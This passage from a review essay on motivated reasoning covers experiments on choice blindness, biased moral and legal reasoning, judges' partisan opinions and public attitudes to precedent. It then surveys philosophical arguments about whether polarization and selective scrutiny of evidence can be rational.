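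This theory predicts that people will search one-sidedly for arguments, because a speaker who wants to persuade needs support for her own view and can leave the objections to her opponent. It also predicts that people will be better at judging other people's arguments than at criticizing their own. Someone thinking alone hears no objections, so she will tend to pile up support for what she already thinks. A group should reason well if its members disagree, but if they agree, it should become more confident without becoming more accurate.

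Striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4. According to Mercier and Sperber, about 10 per cent of people solve such problems alone, but groups reached 80 per cent in some experiments.

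Groups solve the puzzle more often than they would if they relied only on a member who already knew the answer. If one person in ten can solve it, a group of five has a 41 per cent chance of including such a person. In transcripts of the discussions, most participants changed their minds only after someone had convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Sometimes nobody had the whole answer at the start, and the group worked it out by combining members' partly correct answers.

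The card puzzle has an answer that anyone can check once somebody explains it. Most political disputes have no such answer, so the result may have little bearing on an argument over gun rights. Mercier and Sperber do cite research on opinions, in which discussion often moved people's views closer together when they disagreed and strengthened their shared view when they already agreed.

Mercier and Sperber's prediction that people evaluate other people's arguments fairly fits less well with the evidence from political psychology. The students in Edwards and Smith's study rated someone else's one-sentence arguments as weak when they disagreed with the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber could answer that the students were producing counter-arguments at the time, which is when their theory expects bias. That answer is reasonable, since the students did write more refutations of conclusions they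 opposed. But if every biased judgement of an argument counts as producing a reply to it, the claim that people evaluate fairly becomes hard to test.

### Defending answers they never gave

Researchers usually can't tell whether the reasons people give for a view are the ones that convinced them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to get around this problem. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a clipboard. One statement was that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper with some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements underneath. Their ratings were unchanged, so someone who had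 opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

The experimenters asked participants to read some statements aloud and explain their answers, including two of the reversed ones. Participants missed about half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of them missed at least one. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Participants with stronger views on a statement noticed its reversal more often, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals when they had chosen the end of the scale. Hall and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

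During the Swedish election of 2010, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues questioned voters about 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions, such as taxes on petrol and wealth (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). While each of 113 voters filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the voter's original answers. This altered an average of 6.8 answers per person. Voters corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers that they had to explain, usually saying that they must have misread the question, and 92 per cent accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp.

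Their voting intentions also moved 16 points towards the false score on a 100-point scale, compared with a 2-point move among 47 voters with unaltered answers. The researchers concluded that 48 per cent were open to changing sides, when polls put the figure at no more than 10 per cent. But the 48 per cent includes 12 per cent who were undecided before and after, and 6 per cent who began undecided and then chose a side. About 29 per cent left their original side; 10 per cent switched to the other side and 19 per cent became undecided.

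That last effect may not be general. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change, so some trace of the original opinion seems to have survived. *Depolarizing American voters* found that Democrats and Republicans in the United States were equally susceptible to false feedback about their answers. It suggests that people look at the answers they apparently gave and infer why they gave them.

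None of these people had a directional goal that favoured the altered answer. A Swede who wanted higher petrol taxes did not want to find that she opposed them, although she may have wanted to seem consistent. Rationalization can therefore happen without motivated reasoning. The experiments don't show that people usually invent their reasons. There are real arguments on both sides of a petrol tax, and she may have already known them and given more weight to one side. But if people can defend an answer they never gave, a fluent defence is poor evidence of what led them to their opinion.

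### Principles and facts that follow the verdict

What people want to believe may influence their reasoning more when they can choose which principle to apply. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, most of the evidence Kunda collected concerned people's flattering judgements of themselves, while moral judgements are usually about other people. To show that what people want to believe shapes their moral reasoning, researchers need cases in which participants gain nothing.

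In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues asked students whether it was right to kill one man to save a hundred people. In one version, the man was called Tyrone Payton, a name meant to suggest he was black, and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was called Chip Ellsworth III, a name meant to suggest he was white, and the hundred were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, and those who read about Chip were more inclined to endorse the general principle that saving more lives justifies the killing. Conservatives showed no clear difference. In another experiment, conservatives were more accepting of military attacks that would kill civilians when the attackers were American and the victims Iraqi than when the roles were reversed.

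Liberals changed their view of a principle between the two cases, even though the principle doesn't mention race. If they thought the cases differed because killing a black man to save a mostly white orchestra adds a racial injustice, they should have cited that difference instead. When people judged both versions, they tended to apply the same principle to the second as to the first. This fits Kunda's claim that people need a justification that would satisfy an impartial observer. They can pick a convenient principle, but they find it hard to switch to the opposite one a minute later.

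Moral judgments can also affect what people believe about the facts. In *What Dilemma?*, Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto (2013) asked people whether certain policies, including the death penalty and harsh interrogation, were immoral even if they worked. Those who thought so also tended to believe that the policies didn't work and had serious drawbacks, so most people saw little conflict between what was right and what was useful. This pattern could also arise if beliefs about results shape moral views, so Liu and Ditto had people read an essay in favor of the view that the death penalty is inherently right or the view that it is inherently wrong. The essays didn't discuss the death penalty's practical effects, but people who read them changed their beliefs about those effects to match the essay's moral position.

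An essay on whether executions are just should not change readers' beliefs about whether executions deter murder, unless they take a good moral argument as a hint about the facts. The result also supports Haidt's side of the dispute about Julie and Mark, because it shows that people can come to expect harm from an act after judging it wrong.

When the facts are too clear to deny, people can still argue about what they mean. In *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning*, Martin Bisgaard (2019) ran four experiments in the United States and Denmark that gave people good or bad news about the economy. Supporters and opponents of the government both changed their view of the economy to fit the news. But supporters gave the government credit for good news and played down its responsibility for bad news, while opponents did the reverse. When asked to explain in their own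 words, both groups also produced arguments that supported these judgments.

Someone who thinks a government is competent has some reason to blame a recession on something else, so prior belief could explain part of this. Even so, the experiments show that agreeing on facts may do little to settle political disagreement. Two voters can accept the same unemployment figure and each use it to construct a new argument for the party they already supported. Researchers who asked voters only about the figure would wrongly conclude that bias had disappeared.

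### A market for justifications

People can get some of these arguments from others. Kunda thought people needed support for a welcome conclusion, and *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (Williams, 2023) points out that this support takes time and knowledge to produce. When many people want to reach the same conclusion, writers, broadcasters and politicians compete to make it look reasonable, and their audiences reward them with money, attention and status.

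Suppose a million people want to believe that handgun bans fail, and few of them have ever read a criminology paper. A columnist who spends a week finding the weak points in a study that supports bans can give them all the same objections, so they don't need much skill to defend their view. If a rival columnist's objections are more convincing, readers will switch to the rival. Competition should therefore improve the arguments without making the conclusion any more likely to be true.

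On Williams's account, the audience's demand comes first, and a commentator who stops supplying what the audience wants will lose it. This differs from the usual picture of propaganda, in which powerful people put ideas into the heads of a passive audience. The audience's demand helps explain why partisan media offer so much argument and evidence, not just slogans.

The same media could exist without any demand for rationalizations. As the example of the unreliable source showed, someone who wants only the truth will come to trust sources that agree with her, and she may choose her newspaper for that reason. But a reader who is already certain that bans fail learns almost nothing from a fiftieth column saying so. If she keeps reading, she presumably wants something other than information. She might want points to use in her next argument, as Williams would expect, or she might just enjoy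 the column. Williams's account is a plausible theory of how rationalization works on a large scale, but it still needs evidence that separates these motives.

### Judges

Judges must give written reasons for their decisions, and they know what a good legal argument looks like. Some admit that they reach the decision before the reasons. When Richard Posner retired from a federal appeals court in 2017, he told the *New York Times* that he first asked what a sensible outcome would be, and only then whether a precedent stood in the way. He added that Supreme Court precedents were often easy to get around.

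In *Motivated reasoning in the field*, Lu and Chen (2025) examined 318,474 opinions published between 1891 and 2013 by the US circuit courts, the federal appeals courts just below the Supreme Court. They trained language models to predict whether a judge was a Democrat or a Republican from the first 512 words of an opinion, with names and places removed. Other programs made the same prediction from the earlier cases that the opinion cited. Lu and Chen measure motivated reasoning by how well these predictions match the judges' actual parties. A score of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than chance, and 1 would mean the opinions reveal party perfectly.

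The score for prose was always above 0.5 and rose towards 0.8 after 1950. The score for citations was lower but still above chance, and it stayed fairly steady. Lu and Chen suggest that judges have more freedom in how they write than in which precedents they use, since a higher court may reverse a decision that strays too far from precedent.

Lu and Chen argue that these differences reveal motive because of how the courts work. Cases go to judges more or less at random, so Democrats and Republicans deal with similar disputes. The lawyers on each side supply the arguments and precedents before they know who will hear the case, so judges have much the same material to work from. The official code of conduct also tells judges to ignore partisan interests, and Lu and Chen reason that if judges did, nobody could guess their party from their opinions.

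Judges who are randomly assigned the same kinds of cases can still hold different beliefs about law, and presidents choose judges partly for their legal philosophy. A judge who sincerely thinks courts should follow the literal text of a statute will write differently from one who looks to its purpose, even if neither cares which party gains. Sincere legal philosophy and partisan motives can therefore produce the same pattern of opinions, and collecting more opinions doesn't solve this observational equivalence problem.

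The score may also partly reflect dates. Legal language changes over time, and so does the balance of parties on the bench. If Republicans wrote 80 per cent of the opinions in some decade, a program that recognized the decade and always guessed "Republican" would be right 80 per cent of the time without detecting any partisanship. Lu and Chen checked their programs by assigning parties to judges at random, and the scores fell to 0.5. This shows that the programs had found a real pattern, but it doesn't rule out dates as the explanation, because shuffling the parties also removes any link between party and date.

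Changes in the score under different conditions are more informative, because Lu and Chen compared opinions from the same court and year. When a three-judge panel included both parties, the score fell by 0.032 for prose and 0.038 for citations, while dissenting votes became slightly more common. Opinions also revealed less about a judge's party around midterm elections, though not before presidential ones. When the Supreme Court had a vacancy, the citations of judges on the president's shortlist became more partisan, by 0.017, but their prose and votes didn't clearly change.

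Judges write differently when colleagues from the other party are watching, which legal philosophy alone would not explain. Lu and Chen think the scrutiny makes judges tone down their partisanship. A judge on a mixed panel may also need a colleague's vote and adjust the opinion to get it. Either way, she is changing the reasons she presents to suit her audience, as one would expect from Mercier and Sperber's theory. That doesn't mean a wish has distorted what she believes. The shortlisted judges may simply have been trying to impress the president.

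Judges showed no cultural bias on Kahan and colleagues' littering problem, but that problem was invented and their answers had no consequences for anyone. Circuit judges decide real cases, and their opinions show that party affects how they justify their decisions. Both results can be right because the settings differ, but the opinions don't show how much of the party effect comes from motivated reasoning.

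### How the public treats precedent

Courts are supposed to follow their earlier decisions unless they have a strong reason not to, a principle known as *stare decisis*. People who like an earlier decision can use this principle to defend it. Saks and Borgida (2026), in *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, asked Americans about two recent cases in which the Supreme Court had overturned precedent. *Dobbs* (2022) ended the constitutional right to abortion. *Loper* (2024), which few participants knew much about, ended a rule that let federal agencies fill in the details of unclear laws. They first measured participants' support for precedent in general and later asked what participants would have done as judges. The final sample had 270 people.

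Liberals and conservatives supported precedent equally in the abstract, with averages of 3.93 and 3.98 out of 5. On *Dobbs*, views about abortion were the strongest predictor of whether participants would uphold precedent. Being pro-life multiplied the odds of upholding it by 0.15, holding the other measures constant. If a pro-choice participant had an 80 per cent chance of upholding precedent, an otherwise similar pro-life participant would have had a 38 per cent chance. Reading a justice's statement in favour of precedent made no detectable difference in either case.

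General support for precedent predicted people's choices in *Loper* but not in *Dobbs*. Saks and Borgida take this to suggest that people rely on the principle when they have no strong feelings about the case. This is plausible, but the estimates, 0.74 for *Loper* and 0.38 for *Dobbs*, are so imprecise that the true effects may be the same. A pro-life participant could also respect precedent and think that protecting unborn life is a strong enough reason for an exception.

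Other signs of motivated reasoning were mixed. In *Dobbs*, 57 per cent of conservatives and 12 per cent of liberals called the winning argument very or extremely strong. In *Loper*, the figures were 39 and 27 per cent. But the argument given for *Dobbs* was that the Constitution contains no right to abortion. That is the conclusion in dispute, so many participants may have been saying only whether they agreed with it. Participants' politics didn't predict how accurately they remembered either case. Pro-life participants spent longer reading about *Dobbs*, although the decision went their way and people usually spend longer on arguments they oppose.

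A better test would give the same people two cases on issues they cared about equally, with precedent supporting their position in only one. If they appealed to precedent in that case and dismissed it in the other, respect for past decisions could hardly be guiding them.

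## Whether motivated political belief is irrational

Suppose a man who wants handgun bans to fail reads a study that favours them and finds that the researchers left out half the cities with a ban. He looked for flaws because he wants the bans to fail, but the cities really are missing. Whether he is irrational depends on whether we mean that his way of handling evidence doesn't tend to lead to the truth, that his belief is unjustified, or that he is to blame for holding an unjustified belief.

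A belief can fit a person's evidence even when the method that produced it is unreliable. For example, a woman's only newspaper might hide every study that counts against bans. Her method is unreliable, since she would believe in bans whether or not they worked. But her belief fits all the evidence she has, and it seems harsh to blame her if she can't know what the newspaper leaves out. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief is justified. Evidentialists can accept that it is, because they think justification depends on the evidence a person has. Reliabilists would deny it, because they think justification depends on how reliably the person's method leads to the truth.

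Identity-protective cognition may be rational in Kahan's sense, but the wish to keep one's friends is no evidence about guns.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

People tend to examine evidence more closely when it goes against their views. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that the beliefs they reach this way can be reasonable.

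He imagines two ways in which Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, might resist an argument from Socrates that people have immortal souls. In one, Cebes is sure that they don't, so he concludes that the argument must contain a mistake and thinks no more about it. In the other, he is just as sure, but he goes through the argument looking for the mistake and finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. He would have missed this without his prior belief, but now that he can point to the double meaning, his objection is as good as it would be from someone who believes in immortal souls.

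Kelly calls the first response Kripkean dogmatism, after the philosopher Saul Kripke, and thinks it unreasonable. The tempting argument for it is that if bans work, any evidence that they don't is misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. But new evidence may weaken the justification for believing that bans work, and the believer is then no longer entitled to call that evidence misleading. Dogmatism also makes beliefs depend on the order in which evidence happens to arrive. If two equally reliable experts disagree about bans, a dogmatist will side with whichever one she consulted first.

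Kelly raises the same objection to Lord, Ross and Lepper's milder view that people can reasonably give more credit to studies that match a well-supported belief. His objection seems too sweeping, because Bayes' rule can let people distrust a surprising source without making the order of the evidence matter. When two sources of equally uncertain reliability contradict each other, a listener who began with no opinion should end up trusting them equally, since the second report also gives her a reason to doubt the first. The objection does hold against someone who discounts the later study and never reconsiders the earlier one.

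A wish, like a belief, can prompt someone to search for faults in an argument. Kelly mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to find them in arguments that people lack knowledge or free will. Any real fault he found would count as much as if someone who wanted the argument to succeed had found it. But if his wish made him exaggerate how serious the fault was, he would be wrong to remain unmoved by the argument.

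People also look harder for other explanations of results they don't expect. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of a city's ban both think crime had a 60 per cent chance of falling if the ban worked and a 20 per cent chance if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. The opponent then realises that a large new employer may also have reduced crime. If that raises the two chances to 70 and 40 per cent, the opponent's ratio falls to 1.75, while the supporter, who never thought of the employer, keeps a ratio of 3. Kelly argues that both can be reasonable, because how strongly evidence supports an explanation depends partly on which alternatives a person knows about. If evidence includes everything that bears on what a person is justified in believing, the two readers have different evidence even though they saw the same data.

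*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) interprets this position as committing Kelly to calling the lopsided search itself rational. Kelly is fairly cautious about this, treating how long to spend on a study as a practical question that might depend on whether the reader has a plane to catch. He also notes that scientists work harder on results their theories can't explain than on those they can, and sees no obvious reason why individuals should do otherwise.

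### Allowing for a lopsided search

Anyone who knows she searches in this way has to allow for it. Suppose a woman wants bans to work but starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that they do, and reads ten studies on each side. Five studies on each side have a flaw that makes their result no better than a coin toss, and each sound study has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of its conclusion. She checks only the ten unwelcome studies for flaws and correctly rejects five.

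If she now counts ten studies for bans and five against, all at full strength, her estimate will rise to 88 per cent. But about five of the ten she didn't check are probably flawed too, and allowing for this brings her estimate to just under 50 per cent, about where it began. The rise to 88 per cent comes entirely from her failure to look for flaws in the studies for bans, even though all the criticisms she made were correct.

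Kelly thinks that someone unaware of the bias can still be reasonable. He compares her to a person whose only informant about a man called Leopold passes on everything bad and hides everything good. That person can reasonably dislike Leopold until she learns that the informant has been hiding the good things. Kelly admits that the comparison is imperfect, because someone who searches unevenly is her own informant, and suggests that this may be why people feel less sure how to judge her.

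The same reasoning casts doubt on opinions people have held since childhood. An adult may admit that she first opposed gun laws for poor reasons but insist that she has much better ones now. But her thirty years of opposing gun laws have influenced which objections she looked for and found. Kelly concludes that she should usually be less confident than her present reasons suggest.

His defence covers people who find real faults, and it is unclear how many do. Edwards and Smith's students often repeated themselves when they objected to a conclusion, and Thaler's participants put more trust in messages they welcomed, even though the messages contained no flaws to find.

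### When two people should move apart

Selective scrutiny leaves people with different evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe cases in which two people should draw opposite conclusions even from the same evidence.

In one example, two spectators, Alice and Bob, glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is better. In another example, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, and a test then shows high cholesterol. High cholesterol is most likely if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar.

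Suppose, for example, that the test shows high cholesterol 80 per cent of the time in those two cases and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. Doctor A thinks the patient probably has low blood sugar, and doctor B thinks the opposite.

| Doctor | Probability of low blood sugar | Disease 1, before the test | Likelihood ratio for disease 1 | Disease 1, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2.85 | 0.81 |
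| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Both doctors followed Bayes' rule and agreed on how the test works, yet each became more confident in their own original diagnosis. Jern and colleagues proved that this can happen only if something besides the disputed claim affects the evidence, as blood sugar does here. If the test result depended only on the disease, the doctors' beliefs would have to shift in the same direction. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009), an earlier paper, reports simulations in which such divergence was fairly common among the models considered.

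They apply the idea to the 1979 capital punishment experiment. Each student might have thought that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers disagreed with him. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks researchers are so hostile to it that a study will find deterrence half the time if deterrence exists and a tenth of the time if it doesn't. A study finding deterrence is then 5 times as likely if deterrence exists as if it doesn't, while a study finding none is 0.56 times as likely. Together, the two results are 2.8 times as likely if deterrence exists, so reading both studies should make him more confident that it does. An opponent who thinks researchers lean the other way should become more confident that it doesn't.

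This shows that the students could have been reasoning well, but not that they were. Nobody asked them what they thought of researchers, and it would be odd if both sides had good grounds for thinking that most experts were against them. If their suspicion of researchers was unjustified, following Bayes' rule from it would not make the resulting belief justified. Later replications also cast doubt on the polarization that the account explains.

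People do seem able to reason in this way when they have no stake in the answer. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), repeated a medical experiment by Jern and colleagues with 314 American adults. Participants had to decide which of two types of disease a patient had. Each type had a common and a rare variant. Two tests, each right 70 per cent of the time, gave conflicting results. In the condition meant to produce polarization, one test pointed to the common variant of the likelier type and the other to the rare variant of the less likely type, so the first test was more likely to be right. But half the participants had learned that one type was likelier and half that the other was, so the same results should have moved the two groups' estimates of the chance that the patient had a given type further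 apart, from 35 and 65 per cent to 17 and 83 per cent.

About 45 per cent of participants in that condition became more certain of their original view, compared with about 31 per cent in a control condition where the results should have changed nothing. The average change in certainty was nearly the same in both conditions. A model of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind at once fitted the answers better than a model of perfect Bayesian reasoning. Gelpí and colleagues conclude that limited mental resources may sometimes make people polarize less than they should.

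### Polarization that people can see coming

The two doctors couldn't have predicted which way the test would move them, because a low cholesterol result would have pushed each towards the other's diagnosis. Political change is often easier to predict. A student with no opinion on guns who is about to move to a liberal university can guess that she will probably come to favour gun control. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that the usual Bayesian models rule out such predictions for a rational person. If she expects the evidence to raise her confidence from 50 to 80 per cent on average, she should already be at 80 per cent.

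Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that predictable changes in belief can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure how to respond to it. In his main example, a woman called Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P_A_ET can be completed to make a word. If she thinks of "planet", she knows that the answer is yes. If she thinks of nothing, there may be no word, or she may be missing an obvious one.

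Suppose a fair coin decides which word puzzle someone gets. The string of letters has a solution if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. When there is a solution, she finds it half the time. In the usual Bayesian model, she treats every failure to find a word alike and lowers her confidence in heads from one half to one third. In Dorst's model, a string with a solution may look slightly like a word, and she should respond to this even though she can't be sure she has noticed it.

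| What happens | How often | Confidence in heads, usual model | Confidence in heads, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

In the second model, her confidence moves towards the truth in every case. Her average squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, falls from 0.25 before the puzzle to 0.08 after it, compared with 0.17 in the usual model. Yet she can expect her confidence in heads to rise on average, because it moves a long way when there is a word and only a little when there isn't.

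If Haley does hundreds of these puzzles, forgetting each string but remembering how confident she was, she will become almost certain that more than half the coins landed heads, though she knew from the start that this was only about 50 per cent likely. Someone whose puzzles have solutions when the coin lands tails will become almost certain of the opposite. Each puzzle makes Haley more accurate about its coin, but the series makes her less accurate about the total, so a reliabilist could accept her judgement of each coin and reject her opinion about all of them.

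Dorst compares searching a study for flaws to searching for a word. He told MIT News that finding a flaw gives clear evidence against the study, but that someone who finds none often doesn't know what to make of it. Checking a study that favours gun rights will therefore tend to lower a reader's confidence in gun rights, even if she knows this in advance. She also has an honest reason to check the studies she disagrees with, because people are generally better at spotting flaws in those. In computer simulations, groups who always checked the study they expected to learn most from ended up with opinions that were far apart.

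Dorst goes further than Kelly, who thinks people should correct for a lopsided search once they know about it. On Dorst's account, they may have no good way to do so, because they can't tell which of their many judgements are too high.

### Testing the model

Dorst recruited 250 people online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Everyone judged four coin tosses. Some participants saw word puzzles, which had a solution after heads for one group and after tails for the other. The rest saw marbles drawn from an urn. For one group, the urn held one black and one coloured marble after heads, and two coloured marbles after tails. A black marble therefore proved that the coin had landed heads, while a coloured one was weak evidence for tails. For the other group, heads and tails were swapped. Dorst included the marbles as a comparison because their evidence is sometimes weak but never ambiguous.

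| Evidence | Average confidence in heads, group with clear evidence after heads | Average confidence in heads, group with clear evidence after tails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The groups with word puzzles moved further apart, as the theory predicts. But two of the predictions Dorst made beforehand failed. People who got clear evidence after heads were not significantly more confident in heads with puzzles than with marbles. More importantly, people who said they had found no word were about as confident that one existed when it did (42 per cent) as when it didn't (39 per cent). In an analysis he hadn't planned, Dorst counted everyone who was less than fully confident as having found no word, and the difference became significant (52 and 45 per cent).

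In the simple model, those two figures should be 67 and 33 per cent. The participants were much less sensitive to hidden words than Haley was, and their average confidence stayed at about 50 per cent when there was no word. They may have polarized mainly because they didn't lower their confidence enough after an unsuccessful search, which is an ordinary mistake.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the internet forum LessWrong, rejects the idea of ambiguous evidence. It argues that Haley must observe something, even if it is only a feeling that the string looks like a word. If she already has an opinion about how often she gets that feeling when there is a word and when there isn't, Bayes' rule determines how she should update, and she can't expect in advance that her belief will shift in a particular direction. Uncertainty about how to respond would show only that she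 hadn't fully worked out her opinions.

The reply also points out that in the simple model, being word-like is the same as containing a word. Haley should be two-thirds confident that there is a word only when she has missed one, so if she knew that two thirds was the right response, she could be certain that there was a word. Dorst answers that she can't know this. She may know how confident she is without knowing whether that confidence is rational, just as a humble person may be unsure whether he is humble. The two sides disagree about whether people can respond correctly to a clue without being able to tell that they have. That seems possible, since people often recognise a face without knowing how, but it makes the model hard to use as a guide to good reasoning.

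A commenter on the forum proposed two bets with someone who expects to be 52 per cent confident of heads after the puzzle. The commenter would buy a bet that pays a dollar on heads for 50 cents now, and agree now to buy a bet that pays a dollar on tails for 48 cents after the puzzle. One of the bets must pay, so the commenter would spend 98 cents to get a dollar. Another commenter noted that Dorst could refuse to agree the second price in advance. That avoids a certain loss, but Haley would still value the tails bet at 50 cents while expecting to value it at less within seconds.

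Dorst accepts that this shows only that real political polarization might be rational. In support, he cites the finding that people who are better at spotting flaws end up with more lopsided views, but Stagnaro and colleagues, in a larger experiment, did not find that bias grew with skill. The model also concerns people who want to be accurate. What they wish were true could still influence which studies they check, and they would learn something from each check, but the model does not justify exaggerating the flaws.

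### The case for doubting political beliefs

In *Skepticism Motivated* (2020), J. Adam Carter and Robin McKenna argue that motivated reasoning is unreliable and so threatens the justification of many beliefs about politically divisive questions. If someone would have come to believe that handgun bans work whatever the studies showed, her belief is no guide to whether the bans work. Because motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning, she can't rule it out by introspection. Even someone who has reasoned well may therefore have reason to doubt that she did.

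How much this should make people doubt a belief depends on the size of the bias and on the evidence behind the belief. Suppose two people are both 95 per cent sure that bans work. One has relied on four strong studies and the other on twenty weaker pieces of evidence, and each has overrated every item by a factor of 1.2, roughly the bias that Thaler measured. Without the bias, the first person would be 90 per cent sure and the second 33 per cent. Political opinions built up over years from news stories and conversations are probably more like the second person's.

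Hrishikesh Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, argues that the way political opinions cluster casts doubt on whether partisans' beliefs are justified. An American's view on gun control is a good clue to her views on abortion, taxes and climate change, though these questions seem to have little bearing on one another. If she is justified in agreeing with her party on all of them, her party must be reliable on all of them, and the other party, which takes the opposite positions, must be reliably wrong. If her side is right nine times out of ten, the other side is right one time in ten, which is much worse than chance. It is hard to explain why millions of people would be so bad at so many unrelated questions.

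Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, also treats this clustering as a problem, but for the usual rational models rather than for people's beliefs. *Contra Kevin Dorst’s Rational Polarization* quotes his example of Nathan, who has no opinion on whether abortion is wrong or whether guns increase safety, and sees no connection between the two. Nathan should think it 50 per cent likely that the claims are both true or both false. But he is about to take up politics, and he knows that nearly everyone who does so ends up accepting both or rejecting both. He can therefore expect to become more confident that the claims are both true or both false, without having learned any reason why they should be linked.

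One reply is that shared values can explain the clustering. Someone who strongly values tradition may oppose both abortion and high immigration without copying anyone. In the German study, values predicted biased answers better than party did. Shared values explain opinions about what the law should be well, but they explain factual beliefs less well, because valuing tradition is no reason to think that crime is rising or that the climate is stable.

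The factual beliefs could come from the sources people trust, since one early disagreement can lead people to trust different sources on unrelated questions, as in the example of the unreliable source. Parties also define themselves against each other. If one party follows good experts and the other rejects whatever the first proposes, the second will often be wrong even if its supporters are no more prone to error than anyone else.

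These replies show that clustering can arise without motivated reasoning, which weakens it as evidence of bias. But they don't restore much confidence in the beliefs. If someone took a dozen opinions from one set of sources, all twelve depend on her judgement that the sources are reliable. She has an answer to Joshi if she can check that judgement against cases where the facts became clear. But if she trusts the sources mainly because they agree with her, supporters of the other party can defend their opinions in the same way.

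### What people think they ought to believe

Kelly excused people who reason lopsidedly because they are unaware that they do it. Kunda made a similar assumption when she described the illusion of objectivity. But people might know that a wish has influenced them and see nothing wrong with it.

Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo (2021), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, asked people to judge everyday situations in which the evidence favoured one belief and a moral obligation favoured another. For example, the evidence might suggest that a friend had committed a crime, while loyalty favoured thinking him innocent. Across three studies, participants often treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for belief. They required less evidence for a morally good belief than a morally risky one, and sometimes thought a person ought to hold a belief the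 evidence didn't support.

Demanding more evidence before condemning a friend can be sensible. If wrongly condemning him is nine times as bad as wrongly clearing him, it makes sense to wait until his guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. But this threshold applies only to the decision to condemn him. It doesn't justify lowering an estimate of his guilt from 80 per cent to 40, or treating loyalty as a reason to think him innocent.

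In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), Cusimano and Lombrozo asked participants about their own beliefs, whereas the studies above concerned other people's. Participants held some morally desirable beliefs even though they thought they lacked evidence for them. When moral considerations had influenced their judgement, they tended to recognise this and still rate their reasoning as good.

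Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, asked participants what should guide factual beliefs. Many approved of social, emotional and especially moral goals alongside accuracy. People who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias, while people who disapproved showed no sign of one. But in two further experiments, even those who said they valued unbiased reasoning were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral reason to welcome it.

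Four other studies in the thesis test the idea that apparent bias is only sensible caution about surprising claims. Jettinghoff found that people not only doubted good evidence against their preferred beliefs but also treated weak material, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it supported those beliefs. Kelly's and Dorst's defences don't account for this well, because both concern how closely people examine what they would rather not believe. A Bayesian could reply that a story is more credible when it fits what a person already knows, but that would be a reason to believe the story, not to treat it as strong evidence about the general question.

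Approving of an influence doesn't make it a guide to the truth, and someone may approve of moral influences in general without noticing a particular one. But people who notice it can't claim Kelly's excuse. A woman who knows that loyalty has made her think her friend innocent might still defend herself by saying that friendship is worth the risk of being wrong. She would be harder to excuse if she voted for a handgun ban because of a belief formed the same way, since other people would bear most of the risk.

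## What makes people judge arguments more fairly

Psychologists have designed remedies that change people's goals, how they handle evidence, what they know about their own biases, or the setting in which they argue. These remedies are mostly meant for people who want to judge evidence more fairly, or who at least won't resist help. Someone who thinks loyalty is a good reason to believe a friend innocent may not want to judge the evidence more fairly.

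A remedy can make people more accurate without making them fairer. Suppose people read a table correctly 60 per cent of the time when the answer suits their side and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If a clearer layout raises these figures to 75 and 55 per cent, accuracy improves but the gap is still 20 points. A remedy can also narrow the gap without improving anyone's judgement. For example, people who feel watched might rate every argument near the middle of the scale.

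### Rewards and audiences

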